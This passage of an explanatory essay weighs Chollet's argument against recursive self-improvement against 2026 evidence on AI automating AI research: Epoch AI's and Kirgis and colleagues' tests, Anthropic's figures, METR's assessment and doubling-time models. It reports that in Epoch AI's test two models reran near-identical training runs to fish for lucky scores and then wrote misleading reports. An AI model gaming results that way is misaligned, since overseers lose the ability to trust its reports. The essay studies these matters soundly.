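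Chollet's best answer is that the rewriting agent had a better model. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while every agent under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, so it may have been the more capable system overall. The more expensive models that Weco tried did no better than Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks within the budget, which weakens this answer but does not refute it. He could also say that the rewriting agent did not work alone, since people had supplied its models, code and tests. But if using inherited tools means not working alone, then no human has ever worked alone either, and his original observation about human brains no longer supports his argument. The single-mind claim seems false for narrow, measurable skills and still open for research as a whole.

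### When there is no score to climb

AIDE² always had a score to raise, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. Two tests in 2026 came closer to requiring that decision, and the AI systems did much worse on them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Each was given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen it.

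GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline, or 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote misleading reports. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An AI that inflates its own test results would be poor at judging whether its successors had improved.

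Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match its result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

This supports Chollet's argument, but only for those models. SDPO is a hard standard because Epoch AI picked a human idea that had already worked. Most researchers who set out to invent a training method don't find one as good, and a typical human given the same task might have done no better than 15%. The test shows that these models couldn't match a human idea chosen for its success, which isn't enough to establish that no single mind can recursively improve itself.

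Kirgis and colleagues used open-ended questions instead of a fixed score. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' two papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

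The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand hadn't expected this. But the agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

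A second setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. But two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same problems and may have preferred their own approach. Teams of seven and four people wrote the original papers, so the result fits the collective claim at least as well as it fits any limit on single minds.

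It is also unclear how much an AI needs this kind of judgement to build a better AI. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If most of it is raising scores, AIDE² is the better guide to what happens next, and a system with poor research taste could still make a lot of progress.

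## Whether improvement has stayed collective and slow

Even if no AI can yet run a research programme alone, people working with AI might still improve it faster every year. Chollet predicted that they wouldn't. His main evidence is the pace of science.

### Is science linear?

If the number of researchers doubles every 20 years while discoveries arrive at a constant rate, each researcher discovers half as much as 20 years earlier. Chollet thinks something like this has happened. In passages of his 2017 essay quoted in the MIRI reply, he writes that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved linearly for decades on essentially all its measures.

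Life expectancy roughly measures progress in medicine, but physics has no comparable measure. Chollet therefore cites *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 study by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. They used the answers to estimate how often a discovery from each decade would be judged more important than one from another decade. Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest, while ratings in chemistry and medicine rose slightly over the century. Because the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each scientist now achieves much less.

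The method has serious weaknesses. The Nobel committees give about the same number of prizes every year, so if science produced ten times as many great discoveries, most of them would never enter the comparison. People have also had longer to see the value of older discoveries, and today's physicists learned them as the foundations of their subject. And the scientists said only which discovery they preferred, not by how much, so their ratings can't show whether growth is linear or exponential. The study is decent evidence that the best discoveries have not become far more important, but weak evidence about how much science discovers in total.

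Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has looked linear lately, but he blames human bureaucracies for getting in their own way and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have that problem. Boaz Barak thinks science has accelerated, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. Chollet also accepts that this feedback loop exists, but Barak doesn't measure whether it outpaces the growing difficulty of research.

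Yudkowsky cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet. That growth is a counterexample to the claim that no complex system compounds, but it doesn't show that science compounds, since an economy can also grow by adding workers and machines.

### Doubling times

An example makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose the first doubling of some AI capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

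12 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) months.

With k = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, starting at 12 months. Capability grows from 1 to 2 after one year, to 4 after three and to 8 after seven, so it gains the same amount every year, which is Chollet's linear progress. With k = 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. With k = 0.75, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so any number of doublings fits within 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

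| k | Time to grow 8-fold | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 years | 1,023 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 years | about 113 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

No real machine could double infinitely often, so k would have to rise eventually. Yudkowsky accepts this and names the speed of light and the supply of atoms among the limits, but these limits are far above human ability. The table also shows that an explosion is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth in the early years, since after three doublings it is only about eight months ahead.

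Chollet's claim that progress is linear requires k to be about 2. Ruling out runaway acceleration requires only that k be at least 1, so he could be right about that even if progress isn't linear. This would be limited reassurance, because with k = 1 and a doubling time of one year, capability still grows about a thousandfold in a decade.

Bottlenecks change k. Suppose the first doubling takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, and each doubling of capability halves the thinking time but leaves the waiting time unchanged. The doublings then take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, approaching three, so k starts at 0.625 and climbs towards 1. The bottleneck ends the acceleration, as Chollet would expect, but progress settles at four times its original pace. For progress to slow, the waiting time itself would have to grow, perhaps because each doubling needed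 larger experiments than the last.

Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who think 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster involves the same reasoning. If researchers spend a share w of their time waiting, and the waiting doesn't get any shorter, the overall speed-up is

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1,000).

Time spent waiting for experiments limits how much faster researchers can speed up research. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster. For research to go 50 times faster, waiting can take up only about 2% of researchers' time today. If it takes up 10%, the speed-up is just under 10 times, and if it takes up half, the speed-up is only 2 times. Yudkowsky expects faster researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments that finish sooner, so today's share of waiting time may be a poor guide to theirs.

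### What one laboratory reports about itself

AI companies can now give figures for how much their models contribute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

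Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculates from the code figures that coding agents alone more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

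Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows a very large improvement in 11 months at a task that is part of building AI.

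A more open-ended project asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Its score was the share of a gap that the supervision recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

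This result is better than those in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents also had many more working hours than two people could work in a week, and their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. So it mainly confirms that AI does well on a question once someone has defined how to score the answers.

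According to Anthropic, people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. To look for signs that this is changing, the company examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model in November 2025 higher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's higher 64% of the time. But the company had picked moments when the human did badly. In another 127 cases, where the human's choice was strong, the same Claude model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

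Anthropic's experience also gives some support to Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a constraint, and staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic doesn't expect this to stop the acceleration. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic chose which figures to publish and benefits from appearing to be ahead.

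### METR's outside assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated the company's account from inside. The work ran for just over 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

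METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

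When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR was also able to include unreleased models, which make that argument much harder to defend.

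AI needn't be the cause of a faster pace. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI helped in late 2025. But it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

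METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement for the twofold figure, and even more for the 80% share.

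### From twice the pace to an explosion

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material.

AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for other splits, and for causes other than AI, by using a range of two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

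rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If compute stays the same, labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. In the same model, researchers working 1,000 times faster would improve algorithms about 32 times faster, not far from Yudkowsky's guess of 50.

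Even on a fairly optimistic reading, bottlenecks cancel most of the benefit of the extra labour. Chollet is right that improving one part of the system brings much less than a proportional gain overall, but he is wrong to expect no gain in pace at all for that reason.

It is unclear whether the pace will keep rising. If the doubling time fell once, from 12 months to six, and stayed there, k would return to 1 and a thousandfold improvement would take five years instead of ten. METR's data cover about a year of faster progress, too short a period to estimate k with any confidence. Lifland and colleagues expect the acceleration to continue, and forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

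Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks METR's assessment counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too, but doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers can't discover them until they have more compute. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

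### What this does to Chollet's claims

Chollet's claim that improvement is collective has held up well. People at Anthropic choose the goals, Claude does much of the work, and both depend on chips, software and published research from elsewhere. Civilisation is using AIs to build better AIs, as Chollet predicted. No single system in Anthropic's data builds its successor unaided, so his claim that no single mind can recursively improve itself also survives when the mind is a whole frontier model.

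The claim about pace has held up much less well. Chollet wrote in 2017 that the arrival of "better brains" would "not qualitatively affect" the existing loop of improvement. METR compared the same company before and after its models began to do much of the work, and found that the pace had roughly doubled. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so a stretched scale could make steady progress look faster, but that would more plausibly explain a ratio of 1.1 or 1.4 than a doubling. The claim that AI would leave the pace unchanged can now be true only if METR is wrong about either the acceleration or its cause.

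"Centuries" also looks wrong, at least as a forecast from 2017. Within nine years, AI was writing most of the code at a company that builds it. Chollet himself has predicted artificial general intelligence by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a timescale of even one century.

### One mind or thousands of copies

The claim that improvement has stayed collective depends partly on counting the copies of Claude as many contributors. They all run on the same weights, so one could equally describe the agents in the weak-supervision project as one mind working on several things at once. Yudkowsky seems right that the choice hardly matters in practice, since if a thousand copies design a better model, the result is the same whether they are called one mind or many.

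The distinction between a single mind and a group matters more for how quickly AI systems can improve AI than for whether they can. Chollet blames slow progress in science partly on the time it takes to educate researchers, and a new copy of a model needs no education. But each copy sees different files and results once it starts work, and has to pass on what it learns. Cotra makes a related point about her tenfold figure, which means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in one. She distinguishes this from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

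Copies of a model share blind spots, so a thousand of them may also all reject a good idea for the same bad reason. That would make having so many of them less useful for the decisions that people at Anthropic still make.

It is harder to answer Salvaggio's question about what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. When Claude helps train the next Claude, the old weights don't change, and no running copy becomes more capable. Instead, the line of models improves, or perhaps the company that makes them does. If the "self" is a single running program, very little recursive self-improvement is happening at Anthropic, but if it is the whole company, including its staff, computers and models, the process is already under way and, by METR's figures, has sped up.
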